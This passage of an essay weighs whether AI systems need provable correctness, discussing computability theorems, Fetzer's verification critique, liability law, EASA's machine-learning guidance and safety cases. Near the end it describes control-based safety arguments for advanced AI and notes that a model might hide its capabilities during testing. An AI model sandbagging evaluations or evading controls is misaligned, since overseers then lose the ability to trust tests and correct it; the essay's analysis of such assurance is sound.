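The claim that only computable problems have correct and transparent implementations is a theorem, so it isn't open to doubt as the other steps are. But "transparent" in the theorem means that the outcome doesn't depend on how the machine represents the input. Boche and colleagues connect this to the legal debate by saying that such an implementation makes it possible, in principle, to retrace a decision.

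In practice, retracing a decision is much easier. A deployed alarm receives a reading with finitely many digits rather than an exact real number, and the company can store that reading together with the version of the program. (The AI Act has a separate article on such logs.) Anyone can later run the same program on the same reading and will get the same signal, as long as the software adds numbers in a fixed order.

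Suppose the alarm sounds at a pressure of −0.0005, when it should be silent. The log shows that the gauge read 0, that the program sounds the alarm for readings of at least 0, and that the gauge can be off by a thousandth. The implementation is not transparent in the formal sense, because the signal depended on how the gauge approximated the pressure. But the investigator can still retrace the decision and fully explain why it was wrong.

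The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can never guarantee how a program will perform on an actual machine, even when the problem is computable. He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program that runs on a physical machine and causes things to happen. One can prove theorems about the algorithm because its properties follow from definitions, but whether the electrons in a piece of silicon behave as those definitions say is an empirical question.

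A program can be proved correct and still give a wrong result if the processor running it is faulty. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it got some divisions wrong. When it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it returned about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because some entries were missing from a table in its circuits. Such faults still occur. In 2021, engineers at Google reported that in every few thousand machines, a few processor cores sometimes calculated wrongly without giving an error message.

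Fetzer's article angered many computer scientists, and ten of them protested in a joint letter that he had misunderstood the purpose of verification. In their view, nobody in the field claimed that a proof rules out a broken processor. This is a fair description of the practice. A proof removes programming mistakes, which are far more common than faulty circuits, but leaves other sources of error.

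Both sides can thus agree that a proof's guarantee holds relative to a model of the machine. If the law required a guarantee for the machine itself, no device could meet the requirement for any problem, computable or not, and even a pocket calculator would fail. A perfect analog computer of the kind the Munich group considers would need the same empirical assumption as a calculator, that the device behaves as its mathematical model does. People rightly trust calculators, so trust must be compatible with some unproved assumptions about the world. Whether to trust a device then depends on how much evidence supports those assumptions. Digital computers have a long record, whereas nobody has built an exact analog computer.

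### Tasks without a right answer

The claim that many deep learning tasks are not computable assumes that these tasks have a ground truth, and so a function to compute, but many decisions about people have no ground truth.

Suppose 100 people with identical files apply to a bank for a loan, and 92 of them later repay it. Any function of the file gives the same answer for all 100, so it is wrong about at least 8 of them. A machine that calculates exactly with real numbers would do no better. The bank can't have verifiable correctness because it lacks information about the future, not because its hardware is digital.

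Other tasks lack a ground truth because people disagree about the criteria. Two experienced managers may rank the same job applicants differently without either making a mistake.

When a decision about people has a ground truth, that truth is often computable. Suppose a pension is due to anyone who is at least 67 years old and has lived in the country for at least ten years, both counted in whole days. The inputs are whole numbers, and an ordinary program can apply the rule correctly in every possible case. Verifiable correctness is attainable here, and a court could reasonably expect it. If an agency used a neural network instead and sometimes refused a pension to someone who qualified, it could not excuse the error by citing a theorem about real numbers.

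The impossibility results apply most directly to physical quantities, such as pressures, positions and scanner measurements. Boche and colleagues caution that their conclusions about image reconstruction may not carry over to tasks where a network must learn everything from data. They still take limits in such a well-behaved setting as a sign that the same limits occur generally. This seems right for other tasks with continuous inputs and sharp boundaries. The bank faces a different kind of obstacle.

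As a result, the legal demand and the mathematical obstacle rarely apply to the same system. The right to explanation concerns decisions about people, which mostly rest on records with finitely many possible values. The alarm is subject to the mathematical obstacle, but it doesn't decide anything about a person's rights, and the engineer can deal with the obstacle by publishing a tolerance. Some uses, such as identifying people from camera images, fall in between, because they involve decisions about people and light varies continuously. But the identification system receives pixels with finitely many values, and its serious errors are more likely to come from poor lighting or unrepresentative training data than from faces exactly on a boundary.

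### Human error and liability

Boche and colleagues weaken their case considerably by conceding that human intelligence, if it is an algorithm, presumably doesn't satisfy their criterion either, because people have cognitive biases. They also accept that people can use AI systems that don't meet the criterion if they acknowledge the drawbacks.

People rely on judges, doctors and pilots who make mistakes and can't fully explain their decisions. A human operator watching a gauge will sometimes sound the alarm too early or too late when the needle is near the limit. If verifiable correctness were necessary for justified trust, nobody would be justified in trusting a surgeon. One faulty program can make the same mistake in a million places at once, which is a good reason to demand a lower failure rate from a program than from a person. A defender of the strict notion could use this to argue that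 machines should meet a higher standard, but it doesn't show that the acceptable failure rate is zero.

The Munich group concedes that autonomous cars might prevail because of their accident statistics. But they describe this outcome as a severe lack of trustworthiness, and suggest that liability problems after an accident could prevent it. They also make the stronger claim that accountability is impossible without a clear understanding of how the algorithm reached its decision.

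The law can assign liability for an accident without requiring the victim to explain why a car's software steered as it did. Under a British statute whose liability rules took effect in 2021, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim still has to show that the car caused the harm. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

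The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a single wrong output isn't automatically a defect. If the technology is so complex that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

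Understanding the cause of a failure is still useful. If a car fails to brake, the manufacturer, the camera supplier and the company that trained the network will each want to show that someone else was at fault, and a court needs evidence to decide between them. Logs and test records will usually help more than a theorem about the existence of algorithms. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to keep good records, but it doesn't require verifiable correctness.

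### What aviation regulators accept

Few industries are as cautious as aviation, so its treatment of neural networks is informative. Conventional aircraft software is usually held to DO-178C, which requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. The standard requires more evidence for software whose failure would have worse consequences, but it doesn't assign the software a probability of failure.

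This method does not work for a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed the problem in a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA proposes replacing code tracing with *learning assurance*, a planned process for showing with adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the system performs well enough on new inputs.

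In such a process for the alarm, the developers might first describe the conditions in which it will operate, such as the range of pressures, the temperature and how fast the pressure can change. They would show that their data cover these conditions, including rare combinations. They would then train the network, test it on data not used in training, and check that it still works after conversion to run on the aircraft or plant computer. In operation, another program would monitor the conditions and warn the operator if they no longer matched those described.

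Formal methods can supply part of the evidence, such as a proof that small disturbances don't change the output. The EASA paper also calls for explanations. It distinguishes those that engineers and accident investigators need from those that a pilot needs during a flight, when the pilot may have only seconds to react and can't use an analysis of the network's layers.

EASA expects that opening the "black box" far enough may not always be possible, so its paper includes measures to reduce the remaining risk, such as a conventional backup system. The agency's approach is therefore closer to London's than to the Munich group's. It doesn't require correctness on every input, but it doesn't accept a good test score alone either.

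### Safety cases

The British Ministry of Defence defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument combines different kinds of evidence. The company that operates or builds the system writes the case, and a regulator or another independent body examines it.

For the alarm, the main claim might be that the siren sounds whenever the pressure is at or above the limit. The program sounds the siren for readings of at least −0.01, as a precaution. The claim then follows from four smaller ones:

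| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The program signals for every reading of at least −0.01 | a proof about the program | a faulty processor |
| The gauge is never off by more than 0.01 | comparisons with a reference instrument | drift with age |
| The pipe to the gauge never freezes | a heater and inspection reports | a power cut |
| The siren sounds when the program signals | weekly tests | a fault between two tests |

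If all four claims are true, a pressure at or above the limit produces a reading of at least −0.01, which makes the program signal and the siren sound. If the reviewers have a 1% doubt about each claim, they should have up to a 4% doubt about the conclusion. The proof can nearly eliminate the doubt about the program's logic, but about 3% would remain from the pipe, the gauge and the siren. The plant would probably gain more from a second gauge than from a stricter proof.

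Safety cases became widespread in Britain after disasters. In 1988, an explosion on the oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case. Railways, nuclear plants and some developers of driverless cars also use them.

Researchers have adapted the idea to advanced AI. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments that a developer could make. The developer could argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that it would reliably behave well even without those controls. The fourth argument, which a developer might have to use for very capable systems, relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. OpenAI put forward its own proposal on safety cases in September 2026.

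Each of these arguments needs evidence that is harder to get than a gauge's calibration record, even though none includes the claim that every output is correct. To show that a model can't do something dangerous, testers try to make it do so. If they fail 3,000 times, they can bound the success rate of attempts like theirs, but the bound doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker, who would try different inputs. Testers also have to assume that the model isn't hiding what it can do during the tests, which isn't a concern when calibrating a gauge.

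The other weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to be approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the most likely cause of the fire, which was fuel leaking close to a hot pipe. According to the review, the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.
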